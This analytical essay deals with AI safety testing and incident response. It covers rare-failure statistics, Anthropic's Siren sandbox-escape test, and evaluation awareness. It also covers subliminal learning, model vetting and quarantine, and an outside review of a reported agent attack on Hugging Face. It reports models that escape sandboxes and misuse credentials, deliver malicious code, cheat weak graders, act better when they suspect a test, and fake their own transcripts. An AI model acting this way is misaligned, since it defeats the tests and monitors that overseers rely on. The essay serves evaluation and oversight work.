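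The test is still useful after a single failure in 30,000 runs, which raises the upper limit on the failure rate to about 4.7/*n*, or 1 in 6,300. Repeating the test until it passes weakens the evidence far more. A model that fails once in 10,000 runs has only a 5% chance of passing, but a company that tries 20 versions with the same fault has a 64% chance of getting at least one pass, so it should publish every attempt. It should also check its automatic grader against human reviewers, because if the grader detects only half of the failures, the limit after a clean test doubles to 6/*n*.

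### Repeated runs and missing situations

The rule of three treats every run as a fresh draw. But 30,000 runs may consist of 300 runs in each of 100 scenarios. If the scenario alone decides whether the model fails, the repeats add nothing, and the company has 100 results and an upper limit of 3%. Usually the truth lies somewhere between. Survey statisticians estimate the effective number of runs as

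*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*)

where *m* is the number of runs in each scenario and *ρ* (rho) is how strongly the results within a scenario resemble each other, from 0 for no resemblance to 1 for identical results. With 300 runs per scenario and a *ρ* of only 0.1, the 30,000 runs are worth about 970, and the upper limit rises from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 320. A company with money for more testing should usually spend it on new scenarios.

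Running a test more times cannot reveal failures in situations the test leaves out. Suppose 1% of an agent's real tasks involve a broken tool, the agent misbehaves in half of them, and no test scenario includes a broken tool. The agent fails in one of every 200 real tasks, but the company could run its test for years without seeing a failure. Such omissions are the main reason to be careful with a clean result from a new setting, and they also limit the methods researchers have developed for predicting rare failures.

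### Predicting failures too rare to see

A pass or fail is a crude measurement because two prompts can both produce a safe answer even when one has a one-in-a-billion chance of producing a harmful answer and the other has a one-in-a-hundred chance. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measured these chances directly, for example by sampling many answers to the same prompt or calculating how likely the model was to write a particular harmful answer.

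They found that the highest chances grow regularly with the number of prompts. In their formula, each tenfold increase in prompts multiplies the logarithm of the highest chance by the same fraction. Suppose the riskiest of 100 prompts has about a one-in-a-million chance of producing harm, and the riskiest of 1,000 has about a one-in-10,000 chance. The exponent has fallen from 6 to 4, or to two thirds of its size, and another third off brings it to about 2.7. The riskiest of 10,000 prompts should therefore have about a 1-in-460 chance, and the riskiest of 100,000 about a 1-in-60 chance. A company that saw only 1,000 safe answers would have had no warning of this increase.

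When Jones and colleagues used 900 samples to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse came within a factor of ten of the true value. That is impressive for a hundredfold extrapolation, but an error of that size could mean forecasting 100 failures a day when the true number is 1,000. The method also fits its line to only the ten riskiest prompts, so one unusual prompt can change the forecast a lot. And it assumes that the test prompts come from the same mix as the prompts the model will get in use. A forecast based on office tasks would be of little use to OpenAI in predicting what tens of thousands of agents would do when stuck on impossible hacking exercises.

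Another approach is to make the failure more common and then correct for the change. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes how researchers can alter a model's internal calculations to create a less safe copy, sample answers from it, and weight each answer by how likely the original is to write it compared with the copy. If the copy gives a harmful answer one time in ten, and the original is 1,000 times less likely to write those answers, the original's rate is about 1 in 10,000. A few hundred samples can then replace tens of thousands, if the copy fails in the same ways as the original.

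Outsiders usually cannot alter a company's model. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) describes a testing method that requires only sending prompts to a model. The paper applies the method to ten open-weight models and two frontier models, looking for cases in which a model used extreme amounts of resources. It also points out that OpenAI's simulation of how people use its models becomes less informative as events get rarer.

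These methods can strengthen a guarantee, particularly if a company publishes its forecast before release and compares it with what happens afterwards. They work much better for failures that occur in a single answer than for failures that emerge only after an agent has run for days, because even a small sample of such long runs would be expensive.

### A before-and-after test of Claude Mythos

In November 2026, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 along with results from a deliberately weakened sandbox. Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026).

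The test was probably Siren, which *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) described two weeks later. Siren gives an agent a routine task in a sandbox with a flaw that lets it get out, and places something useful outside. It has more than 1,700 scenarios and 26 kinds of faulty sandbox, according to *Anthropic 推出 Siren 蜜罐系统* (杨, 2026), a report for the Chinese technology site DoNews. Some tasks add pressure, such as a tight deadline, but none gives the agent permission to leave the sandbox.

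Anthropic distinguishes between reaching outside the sandbox, using what is there, and using it without reasonable justification. The 39% and 3.1% figures appear to cover any use, justified or not. The rate of unjustified use was 25.8% for Mythos 5, 12.7% for Mythos 5.1, and between 0.6% and 1.6% for Mythos 5.2 and the Claude 5.5 models.

If the headline figures come from 1,700 scenarios, they represent roughly 660 failures for Mythos 5 and 53 for Mythos 5.2, and chance cannot explain the gap. Some scenarios probably resemble each other because they share one of the 26 sandboxes. But even if the correlation between scenarios in the same sandbox (*ρ*) were 0.1, the test would still be equivalent to about 230 independent scenarios, and the plausible range for Mythos 5.2's failure rate would be only about 1.5% to 6%.

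Mythos 5.2 used outside resources much less often in this test, but the reason is less certain because the two models differ in many ways. Anthropic thinks training examples and exercises about respecting limits may have helped, but it has not fully established the cause.

Readers could easily take the headline of Kovacs (2026), *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*, to mean that the model now stays inside its sandbox. In Siren, Mythos 5.2 and the Claude 5.5 models still reached outside, or tried to, in 21% to 32% of scenarios, but misuse of what they found there has mostly disappeared.

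Anthropic designed the scenarios to be tempting, so the 3.1% rate also does not measure how often Mythos 5.2 misbehaves in ordinary work. If one real task in 1,000 offered a similar temptation, the model would use outside resources in about one task in 32,000, or about 31 times a day over a million daily tasks. Calculating the actual rate requires knowing how often such temptations occur, so a company that reports a failure rate should also estimate how common the tested situation is.

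### When the model suspects a test

Mythos 5.2 was also more likely than other recent Claude models to say it suspected it was being tested, and Anthropic acknowledged that this makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict. If a model behaves well only when it suspects a test, good test results are very weak evidence of how it will behave outside tests.

Suspicion of being tested might explain the whole improvement. Suppose Mythos 5.2 never used outside resources when it suspected a test, and otherwise behaved exactly like Mythos 5. It would have had to suspect a test in 92% of the scenarios to bring the rate down from 39% to 3.1%. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), AISI reported that a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases.

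However, a model can consider the possibility that it is being tested without acting on it. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) cites a figure from the Mythos 5.2 system card, the safety document that Anthropic publishes with a new model. Investigators looked inside the model during an automated audit and judged that awareness of being tested had shaped a choice in 43% of transcripts, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1. If 43% also held in the sandbox test, then even on the worst assumption, awareness would reduce the rate only from 39% to about 22%, and something else would have to account for the rest of the drop.

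Cheema's main criticism is that Anthropic measured how common the model's awareness of being tested was but hardly estimated how it affected the model's behaviour. The obvious experiment is to change only what the model believes about being tested. peralice (2026) tried a small version of this with Claude Fable 5.2 in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model, with strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards on Fable.

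In a task that tempted the model to cheat, peralice added one sentence saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Cheating fell from 34% to 7%. The same sentence had little effect on Fable 5.1, whose cheating rate fell from 57% to 53%. The test took a couple of days and covered only one environment, and peralice calls the result very tentative. But if awareness of being tested had an equally large effect in every one of Anthropic's sandbox scenarios, the rate without it would be about five times 3.1%, or 15%, which is still far below 39%. Most of the improvement may well be genuine, but the evidence is too weak to rule out a smaller one.

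Fable 5.2 also cheated less than Opus 5.5 across peralice's wider set of traps, about 10% of the time compared with 30%. But it still took unfair shortcuts on an ordinary programming benchmark with exploitable flaws, and peralice's provisional view was that it exploited weak graders about as much as Opus 5.5 did. One would expect this pattern from a model that has become better at spotting traps.

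AISI had the same difficulty with its simulated attacks. Mythos 5.1 delivered malicious code in 0.3% of runs and Opus 5.5 in none, but both suspected they were in an alignment test far more often than Mythos 5 had. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes Anthropic and AISI as disagreeing about whether better training or test awareness explains the change. Järviniemi and colleagues could not separate the two explanations, and these results alone are not enough to do so.

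Counting how often a model mentions being tested can badly understate how often it suspects a test. Mythos 5 mentioned the possibility of an alignment test in its reasoning in only 2% of AISI's runs, but when the researchers asked it afterwards what the exercise was for, it identified an alignment test 45% of the time. The question may have prompted some of those answers, but a model can clearly suspect a test without mentioning it.

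A model that suspects its environment is simulated may also attack more readily than it would on the real internet, because it thinks nobody can get hurt. GPT-6 Astra delivered malicious code in 32% of runs, but in 89% of runs it wrote in its reasoning that the results from its tools were fabricated. Järviniemi and colleagues still recommend treating such behaviour as important evidence of a fault. The July incident supports this recommendation, because Mythos 5 called its target simulated when the target was a real person.

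A company can reduce the uncertainty by running each scenario with and without a statement that it is a test, and by suppressing the model's internal awareness of being tested, as Anthropic did with Sonnet 4.5. It can also compare the test results with records of real use. If monitors find the failure more often in real use than the test results suggested, the test is too easy for the model to recognise or leaves out some condition of real use.

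### OpenAI's test under production conditions

OpenAI tested how often a model compromises infrastructure during ExploitGym. Adding the ChatGPT system prompt and surrounding software may have reduced the rate a hundredfold. Adding the system prompt and software from Codex, OpenAI's coding product, could reduce it to less than 1% of its earlier level, though OpenAI describes the Codex experiments as preliminary.

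A ratio alone does not show how often the failure will happen, because that also depends on the rate before the change. If the model compromised infrastructure in half of its runs before the change, a hundredfold drop leaves a rate of 1 in 200, or about 100 agents out of 20,000. If it did so in 1 run out of 100, the same drop leaves a rate of 1 in 10,000, or about two agents out of 20,000.

The result is good news for OpenAI's customers, who use the model in roughly those conditions. But the higher rate is the relevant one for the research setting of July, because it comes from runs with the kind of short, generic system prompt that OpenAI uses to evaluate research models.

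Anthropic's sandbox test shows how strongly a model's behaviour depends on its surroundings. When the system prompt described the sandbox, stated its limits and told the model to stop and report a problem, models reached outside the sandbox 68% to 96% less often. Anthropic then added a tool for reporting holes and a second system that checked actions before they ran. With all three measures, unjustified use fell from 25.8% to 0.1% for Mythos 5, and to 0% for the five other models. If each model went through 1,700 scenarios once, the rule of three gives a 95% upper limit of about 1 in 570 on the true rate for a model that scored 0%.

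OpenAI could bring part of this protection into its research. The safeguards that block hacking have to stay off for the models to attempt ExploitGym. But an instruction to stay within the exercise doesn't stop a model from attacking the intended target, so OpenAI could probably keep that instruction and still measure the model's skill. It would need to rerun the infrastructure test in that exact setup, with some impossible tasks, the highest reasoning effort, and many agents that can leave each other messages. A low failure rate on that test would be evidence that what happened in July is less likely to recur.

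OpenAI also needs to keep testing with the generic prompt. If the failure rate with safeguards stays low while the rate without them rises from one model to the next, the safeguards are preventing more failures, and a gap in them will let more through.

### Training on the test

When engineers see which scenarios a model fails, they naturally train it on similar ones. The score can then improve without much change in the model's behaviour elsewhere, as Kutasov and colleagues found with blackmail. This can happen without cheating. A company may publish its scenarios and later collect them from the internet as training data, or its engineers may try ten fixes and keep the one that scores best, which gradually fits the model to the test.

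Anthropic suspects that exercises about respecting limits helped its newer models. If those exercises resemble Siren's 26 sandboxes, the drop from 39% to 3.1% is weaker evidence than if they look quite different. Anthropic could settle much of this by building several new kinds of sandbox and testing Mythos 5.2 in them before anyone trains on them.

A company can write fresh scenarios for every model version and report the old and new results separately. If a model fails in 1% of the old scenarios and 8% of the new ones, the gap suggests how much of the improvement is limited to the old scenarios, provided that an earlier model failed equally often on both sets. An automated pipeline like AISI's makes fresh scenarios easy to produce. But scenarios from one pipeline may share a recognisable style, so people should write some by hand or adapt them from real records.

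Tests by different organisations are useful for the same reason. Between Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1, the rate of delivered attacks in AISI's scenarios fell from 60% to 0.3%, while unjustified use of outside resources in Siren fell only from 25.8% to 12.7%. The tests set different tasks, so both results could be right, but a company free to choose which one to report could describe the same update as a near-complete fix or a modest improvement.

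### Retiring the test too soon

A company should be slow to drop a regression test, even if several versions in a row have passed it and running it again seems like a waste of money. AISI's results for three OpenAI models show why. GPT-5.5 delivered malicious code in none of its runs, but its successor GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 7% and GPT-6 Astra in 32%. If OpenAI had been using this test and had retired it after GPT-5.5's clean result, it would have missed the rise.

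In its runs, GPT-5.5 sometimes developed and tested attacks on outsiders without delivering them, and when it stopped, it mainly cited practical obstacles. Opus 5.5 also delivered no attacks, but it mostly stopped because it judged an attack harmful or outside the task. A clean result that depends on a model being unable to carry out an attack will probably not last as models become more capable. Testers should therefore record why each run was clean and count failed attempts.

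An update can also fix one fault and make another worse. Mythos 5.1 improved on Mythos 5 in both sandbox misuse and simulated attacks. Yet Anthropic found it less honest under pressure than recent Claude models, because it more often followed system prompts that told it to state things it knew were false. An outside tester also saw it exploit a sandbox flaw to read files outside the sandbox, which Anthropic rated low in severity. OpenAI's sycophantic GPT-4o update of April 2025 followed a similar pattern. A company therefore has to rerun all its old tests after each update, including those for faults that nobody was working on.

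Rerunning every old test gets expensive as the collection grows. A company can save money by running each test fewer times on minor updates and the full number of times on major ones, as long as it reports the weaker limit on the failure rate that fewer runs can establish. It can drop a test of the old package service once it has removed the service from its network. It should keep a test of whether agents attack outsiders for as long as it runs agents that could.

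## Vetting people and models

A regression test can stop a company from releasing a faulty new version. After a serious incident, the company also has to decide what to do with the model that failed, which may still be running, and whether the people who ran it should keep their jobs. Governments face a similar decision after a war or a dictatorship, when the police officers and soldiers who committed abuses often still have their jobs and weapons.

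### Judging individuals or dismissing a group

Governments often respond with vetting. De Greiff (2015), in *Promotion of truth, justice, reparation and guarantees of non-recurrence*, defined it as a formal process that screens individuals' behaviour and assesses their integrity by objective criteria to decide whether they are suitable for public employment. In a purge, a government instead dismisses people for belonging to a party or organisation, whatever each of them did.

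De Greiff's example of a purge is Iraq. In May 2003 the Coalition Provisional Authority, through which the United States and its allies governed after their invasion, dissolved the army and security services. It also dismissed officials who held senior rank in Saddam Hussein's Baath Party, whether or not they had harmed anyone. Many officers with military training then joined the insurgency, and the government lost much of its ability to keep order.

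De Greiff thinks vetting can prevent abuses mainly because it breaks up the networks that committed them. He compares it to a measure against the mafia, because some members would never have committed a crime without the organisation. Vetting can also remove people who would obstruct other reforms. In Morocco, campaigners said parts of the security services refused to help the truth commission partly because officials who should have lost their posts still held them. De Greiff doubts that vetting deters anyone, because an officer who commits abuses can rarely predict whether a later government will be strong enough to act on them.

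He also admits to a "relative dearth of successful experiences". The International Center for Transitional Justice, a research and advocacy group, likewise concluded in a summary of its research project that many vetting processes were "handled poorly and unfairly".

### Bosnia: 23,000 files and a closing date

When the war in Bosnia and Herzegovina ended in 1995, the country had about 44,000 police officers. Many were former soldiers or paramilitaries with little training, and some were suspects in war crimes. A UN mission oversaw large cuts to the force, then vetted the remaining officers between 1999 and 2002. Officers filled in a questionnaire and received provisional permission to work while the mission checked their backgrounds. Its staff searched the records of the war crimes tribunal in The Hague, collected accounts from victims and wrote to schools about diplomas. Certification required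 Bosnian citizenship, the right education and a completed training course. The mission rejected officers who had a history of abuse or had lied on the form.

According to de Greiff, the mission vetted more than 23,000 officers and found about 200 with questionable wartime records. After further investigation, it removed about 60 on human rights grounds and about 500 for other reasons. He considers 60 very few because men in uniform had committed so many of the war's crimes.

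Other counts differ. The Venice Commission, which advises the Council of Europe on constitutional law, reported in *On a possible solution to the issue of decertification of police officers* (2005) that 16,762 officers were certified and 598 rejected. The European Stability Initiative, a think tank, reported in *On Mount Olympus* that about 18,000 were screened and 793 declared unfit, but the 793 include at least 150 cases that the mission never finished. Office workers probably explain much of the difference in the totals, since a United Nations report from before final certification counted 24,800 registered personnel, about a third of them administrative staff.

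Partway through, the mission made its own task harder by adding a rule against officers living in refugees' homes. The rule was reasonable, but it required new information from everyone on the register. Staff found nearly 8,000 illegal occupations and lost a lot of time. Final certification began only in August 2002, and the mission was due to close on 31 December. A former employee told ESI that staff had verified the diplomas of only 20% to 30% of officers.

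Rejection meant a lifelong ban from police work, in a country where jobs were scarce. Officers had eight days to appeal against a refusal of final certification. They could not see the evidence or appear before the panel, which was made up of the mission's own staff. In UN News' *UN mission explains screening process for Bosnian police officers* (2002), the mission defended its approach as "similar to a recruitment process" and independent of any trial. But a serving officer had much more to lose than a job applicant. The Venice Commission noted that a ban also implied that the officer was incompetent or had committed a crime, and concluded that officers should have been able to get the decision reviewed.

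In 2007 the UN Security Council let the banned officers apply for police jobs again, under certain conditions. But it ruled out any review of the original decisions, as Christian Schwarz-Schilling, the senior international official in Bosnia, explained in *Turning the Page*. An officer whom the mission had rejected by mistake could therefore apply for a job but could not have the decision overturned.

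Despite its criticism, ESI said the UN played an important part in making Bosnia's police fairly effective. Vetting may have helped, but the mission also retrained officers and, at full strength, had some 2,000 foreign monitors watching them, so nobody can tell how much of the improvement came from removing 60 people.

### El Salvador: the fifteen who stayed

El Salvador's vetting programme was smaller and targeted more senior people. The peace accords that ended its civil war created an Ad Hoc Commission of three civilians. Between May and September 1992, they reviewed the records of about 2,000 army officers and named 102 for removal. This was vetting in de Greiff's sense because the commissioners judged each officer's record, although newspapers called it a purge.

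President Alfredo Cristiani had until 1 January 1993 to act. He removed 87 of the 102 officers. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Purge of Salvadoran Officers Fails to Punish 15, U.N. Says*, he wanted to keep eight of the others until his term ended in 1994, including the defence minister, General René Emilio Ponce, and to send the remaining seven abroad as embassy attachés. Cristiani said he was trying to avoid unrest in the army. The UN Secretary-General told the Security Council that the arrangement broke the peace accords.

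In March the truth commission said Ponce had ordered the 1989 murder of six Jesuit priests, their cook and her daughter, which he denied. The Peace Accords Matrix's *Military Reform* records that the army finally issued an order removing the last fifteen officers on 30 June. At the ceremony Cristiani praised Ponce and three other retiring generals for their "merit, efficiency and loyalty".

All four had graduated from the military academy in 1966. The Los Angeles Times' *Under U.N. Orders, Salvador Purges Top Army Officers* (1993) describes how classmates rose through the ranks together and demanded unwavering loyalty from each other. With that group gone, Cristiani had to choose commanders from the class of 1969 and later. This came much closer to breaking up a network than anything the UN achieved in Bosnia, although it involved about a tenth as many people. It also shows why a company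 should report who remains on a list as well as how many names it has removed.

### Whom should an AI company screen?

Two groups at an AI company deserve attention after an incident, starting with the people who can alter a live model by editing its system prompt, replacing its weights or switching off a safeguard. One careless or malicious change can reach every user within minutes. In 2025, xAI blamed an "unauthorized modification" for an episode of this kind. Screening these people is fairly uncontroversial. The company can list who has access, ask whether each person needs it, and check the logs for changes made without a second person's approval. It can remove access from anyone who fails the check without firing them.

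The other group is harder to judge because its members saw a warning and carried on. On 27 June 2026, OpenAI's on-call staff let the ExploitGym test continue after an alert, and it is unclear whether they should still be on call.

Many safety engineers would object to the question. The psychologist James Reason, who studied hospital and power station accidents, argued in 2000 that blaming the person who made the last mistake leaves in place the conditions that provoked it, so someone else soon makes the same mistake. One test from this tradition is to ask whether a competent colleague with the same information would have done the same. In June the answer may well have been yes, because OpenAI did not yet have its rule about pausing a run within 30 minutes. If OpenAI had replaced the on-call staff and changed nothing else, the new staff would probably have given the same advice.

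Blame also discourages reporting. US aviation regulators generally waive the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reports it within ten days to a confidential system run by NASA, because they value the information more than the fine. In a 1996 study of hospital wards, Amy Edmondson found that better-led nursing teams had more recorded medication errors, apparently because nurses were more willing to admit them. An engineer who expects to be dismissed for misreading an alert has a reason to avoid examining alerts closely. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in October 2026 raised a similar fear about open disagreement.

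These arguments are strong against punishing the person nearest to the accident, but weaker when applied to senior managers. "The system" includes whoever sets the deadlines, decides how many people watch the alerts and can overrule them. A manager who repeatedly continues after warnings is one of the conditions that Reason wanted companies to change. De Greiff similarly defends vetting as a way to disable a structure and puts little faith in it as a punishment. So a company can take the systems view seriously and still remove someone from a position of authority. It should look hardest at the people with the most power to stop a run, as El Salvador's commissioners looked to those in power when they named the defence minister.

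Two milder forms of vetting that de Greiff describes would suit an AI company. In one, Poland in the late 1990s asked officials whether they had collaborated with the communist secret services. Those who admitted it kept their jobs, and those who lied lost them. A company could promise that staff who give a full account of their part in an incident will keep their positions unless they acted recklessly or meant harm, while anyone who hides or alters records will lose access. This would reward the honesty that an investigation depends on.

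In Argentina, civil society groups won the right to make submissions when parliament debated promotions to the army's highest ranks, and officers with questionable pasts tended to retire rather than face the submissions. Similarly, an AI company could consider how candidates have handled past warnings when it chooses who may approve a dangerous test.

In either case the company should avoid the mistakes made in Bosnia. The person should see the evidence, have time to answer it and be able to appeal to someone who was not involved. A loss of authority should last for a stated period, because a lifelong ban for one bad judgment on a night shift would be disproportionate.

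### OpenAI's quarantine

For models, the most detailed public example is OpenAI's shutdown of the research model's family after the Hugging Face break-in. It stopped all training and use of these models and their derivatives, locked the weights, moved the checkpoints to restricted storage, removed the available copies from their original locations and began changing the encryption keys. Staff at first missed one checkpoint, which hardly anyone used.

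Locking a model away is better than deleting it, since investigators need the checkpoint to rerun the failure.

An AI company needs a register before an incident so that it does not miss a checkpoint. The register should list every checkpoint, where its copies are, which model it came from and which later models learned from its outputs. Without one, a promise to withdraw a whole model family depends on people's memories. Police vetting has faced a similar problem. De Greiff notes that some countries were not ready to vet their police because nobody knew who the police were. Burundi had to hold a census in 2008 and issue service cards, which also let it find "ghost" officers who drew salaries but did not exist.

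OpenAI treated the other model involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, differently. One agent running on Sol executed code on a Hugging Face production server, and another copied rows from a private dataset into a public one, but OpenAI went on offering GPT-5.6 to customers. This is defensible, because Sol played a smaller part and customers get it with safeguards that the July tests lacked. But OpenAI judged Sol by the conditions in which people use it, and the research model by its lineage. A guarantee should specify which standard applies to which model. Otherwise a company can choose the more convenient one each time, and it has a reason to be more lenient with a product that earns money than with a prototype.

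### How a model can pass on a trait

Withdrawing a model's descendants makes obvious sense when they started from its weights, since those weights produced the behaviour. The case is less obvious for descendants that only learned from text the model wrote, through a common method called distillation. If that text shows an agent breaking out of a sandbox, the new model may learn to do the same. The company can filter out such examples, but research on subliminal learning suggests that filtering may not be enough.

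The experiments, which Alex Cloud and colleagues published in 2025, use a "teacher" model and a "student" model. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes a typical setup. Researchers tell the teacher that it is obsessed with cats, then ask it to continue lists of numbers such as "845, 778, 982". They train the student on the resulting numbers, which contain no references to cats. When they ask the student about its favorite animal, it sometimes gives answers like "Purrfect! Cats, of course!"

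In one of Cloud and colleagues' tests, a student model named the owl as its favourite animal about 12% of the time before training on number lists from a teacher model that favoured owls, and about 60% of the time afterwards. To test a more worrying trait, they used a teacher that had become broadly misaligned after training on insecure computer code, and removed numbers with sinister associations, such as 666, from its lists. The student still gave misaligned answers to nearly 10% of open-ended questions, compared with under 1% for students of normal teachers.

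The effect appeared reliably only when teacher and student had the same base model, meaning that both started from the same numbers before their final training. A short calculation shows why this matters. Suppose both start from the same point, and the teacher then moves a small distance Δ<sub>T</sub>. Its outputs change by about *J*Δ<sub>T</sub>, where *J* is a table of how much each output shifts when each number in the model shifts. If the student takes one small training step to reduce the squared difference between its outputs and the teacher's, it moves in the direction

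Δ<sub>S</sub> ∝ *J*ᵀ*J*Δ<sub>T</sub>

Multiplying the two movements together shows whether they point the same way:

Δ<sub>T</sub> · Δ<sub>S</sub> ∝ |*J*Δ<sub>T</sub>|² ≥ 0

A square cannot be negative, so the student never moves away from the teacher, even if the outputs have nothing to do with the trait. If the two models start from different points, each has its own *J* and the result no longer holds. But the calculation covers only one small step and does not predict how strongly a given trait will transfer.

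Researchers dispute how far the effect extends. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes it to LoRA, a cheap training method that adjusts a small add-on and leaves the model's original numbers unchanged. If that is right, a company that retrains the whole model may have much less to worry about. But the paper concentrates on models with published weights, because OpenAI does not disclose how its fine-tuning service works, and OpenAI's models were among those that showed the effect reliably. Cloud and colleagues also saw a version of it in a small image-recognition network without LoRA. It is too early to dismiss the risk, although passing on a taste for owls is very different from passing on a habit of probing networks for days.

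A company should therefore check the teacher model that generates its training data as well as the data itself. OpenAI plans to do both, by filtering synthetic data more strictly and testing the alignment of the models it uses as teachers. Testing the teacher is more useful against hidden traits, because a filter that looks for bad behaviour will pass a list of numbers even if training on it would transmit such a trait.

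A company could set its default response according to how each model is related to the one that failed:

| Relation to the failed model | How the fault could reach it | Default after an incident |
|---|---|---|
| Copy | Identical weights | Shut down |
| Earlier checkpoint | The fault may already have developed | Shut down until tested |
| Later version trained from it | Inherited weights | Shut down until tested |
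| Trained on its outputs, same base model | Visible examples, and perhaps hidden traits | Pause and test; retrain without the outputs if it fails |
| Trained on its outputs, different base model | Mainly visible examples | Filter the data and test |
| Unrelated, but running in the same environment | Notes, tools or passwords left behind | Pause until staff have cleaned the environment |

The last row covers cases like that of 19 July, when agents running on a different model used what earlier agents had left behind.

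### Letting a model back in

OpenAI decides whether to turn models back on separately for each kind of work, with limits on the environment, network access and prompts, and with monitoring and review. Those are sensible conditions of use, but a company also needs to show that the model has earned its return. Before readmitting a model, it should meet these criteria:

- It has accounted for every copy and descendant in its register.
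- It has a fix that passes a regression test, with fresh scenarios and a pass mark set in advance, under the weakest safeguards the model will have in use.
- Somebody who does not need the model for their own work made the decision and published the reasons.
- The model returns to a few named tasks first, with a written rule for withdrawing it again.

The company should not set a deadline for a model to pass vetting. UN staff in Bosnia cut corners because their mission was about to close, and a team with a release planned for next month will feel similar pressure.

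If a model cannot meet the criteria, the company can train a replacement from a checkpoint that predates the fault, provided the checkpoint passes the same tests. Renaming the old model and training it further should not count as a replacement.

### Where people and models differ

Vetting a model is in some ways much easier than vetting a person. Investigators in Bosnia had to reconstruct what someone did in a village ten years earlier. In Liberia, the authorities published serving police officers' names in newspapers and received only four complaints, all of which proved false. An AI company can put a model back in the same situation a thousand times, and a result for one copy applies to every identical copy under the same conditions. It can also change the model and test it again. The main complication is that a model may behave better when it suspects a test, as an officer may when an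 inspector is present.

Copying also makes a model harder to remove than a police officer, because copies of a withdrawn model may remain on a forgotten server or with an outside partner.

The moral difference is larger. A dismissed officer has a livelihood, a reputation and a right to answer the charge, so a fair government needs evidence about that particular officer. Nobody owes a model a hearing on those grounds. OpenAI could shut down a whole family of models on suspicion, though doing the same to a group of people would be a purge. This was reasonable because related models share weights or training, whereas two Baath Party members might have shared only their membership. The burden of proof can also be reversed. Vetting programmes usually remove people only if they probably committed abuses, but a company can withhold a model until it has good evidence that the model is safe.

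A company that withdraws a model has obligations to the people who depend on it. A hospital or a small business may have built its work around the model, so the company should tell customers in advance which failures would lead to a withdrawal and keep an older, tested model ready to take over. A company that publishes a model's weights must vet the model first, because it cannot later stop people who downloaded them from running it.

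## Independent monitoring

When a company promises to keep a register of its models, rerun its old tests and record who approved what, it also holds all the records that would show whether it did. An independent monitor is an outside body with the access to check whether promised measures exist and work. AI companies have begun to invite such bodies in and call their work independent, but the word covers very different arrangements.

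### What independence consists of

A company can publish its answers to six questions before a monitor starts work:

- Who appoints the monitor and pays for the work?
- Who decides what the monitor may investigate?
- What can the monitor see, and can it run the model and question staff?
- How long does the work last?
- Who decides what the public may read?
- Who can order a halt if the monitor finds something dangerous?

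A monitor's independence, access and power to compel action cannot substitute for one another. A professor who takes no money from a company but sees only the slides it prepared can confirm very little. UN observers in El Salvador had access but no power to make the government act.

The best evidence that it matters who appoints and pays an auditor comes from Gujarat, India, where industrial plants had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. The auditors depended on the plants for their next job, and many reported readings just under the legal limit when the true figure was above it. In an experiment published in 2013, Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan chose about half of 473 plants at random, assigned an auditor to each, paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central fund and had other engineers repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were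 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the limit, and the plants then polluted less.

The researchers changed several things at once, so nobody can tell how much of the improvement came from the payment alone. Repeat measurements are also easier at a chimney than with an AI agent. Still, people in the same profession told the truth far more often once the plants could no longer choose who checked them.

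### Six days at OpenAI

After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI asked METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, which works on controlling AI systems that may not be trustworthy, to study how its agents had behaved. OpenAI (2026) also announced that CrowdStrike, a security company, was helping to check its understanding of what the models had done in OpenAI's and Hugging Face's networks, and that OpenAI's own Safety and Security Committee was overseeing the review.

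Three people did the METR and Redwood study: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood, who worked under contract to METR. METR took no fee but accepted about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models for the analysis.

The investigators planned to spend two days at OpenAI's premises at the end of July. OpenAI first gave them about 80 transcripts of agents at work, then about 200 more. To estimate how much was missing, the investigators took a random sample of messages from their separate copy of the agents' message board and tried to find the agent that had written each one in the transcripts. They could find the writer for only three of 15 messages about the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI repeated the check on a larger scale and estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the activity.

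OpenAI then collected a much fuller set and invited the investigators back in mid-August, as it had earlier that month. By the end they had about 1,300 transcripts and could trace 93 of 100 random messages to the exact action that produced them. Any monitor could check two separate sources against each other in this way, because a company that leaves out records, by accident or on purpose, will find it hard to leave out the same events from both.

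According to the timeline Redwood Research published with the report, the investigators learned only on their third visit that agents had succeeded in faking parts of their own transcripts. They would have missed this if they had stopped after the planned two days. OpenAI deserves credit for letting them return, but the investigators had no right to return, and a less cooperative company could have refused.

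Their access had other limits. They spoke in some depth with nine researchers, whom they found forthcoming, and could ask for more data, but they could not search OpenAI's systems themselves. They also could not run the model responsible for most of the attack, which OpenAI had locked away from its own researchers too. So they could read what the agents had done, but could not run experiments to test why.

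### What the outsiders added, and what they could not ask

OpenAI, METR and Redwood published their reports on the same day, 26 August. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, credited METR and Redwood with more detail about the message board. The two groups counted more than 70,000 messages and files, and found that about 700 of the 1,200 agents on the board had joined the attack. Forlini pointed out that OpenAI's report left out the prompt its researchers had given the agents. METR and Redwood did describe the prompt, which said that agents were to use one intended flaw in the target software and would fail if they used any other route.

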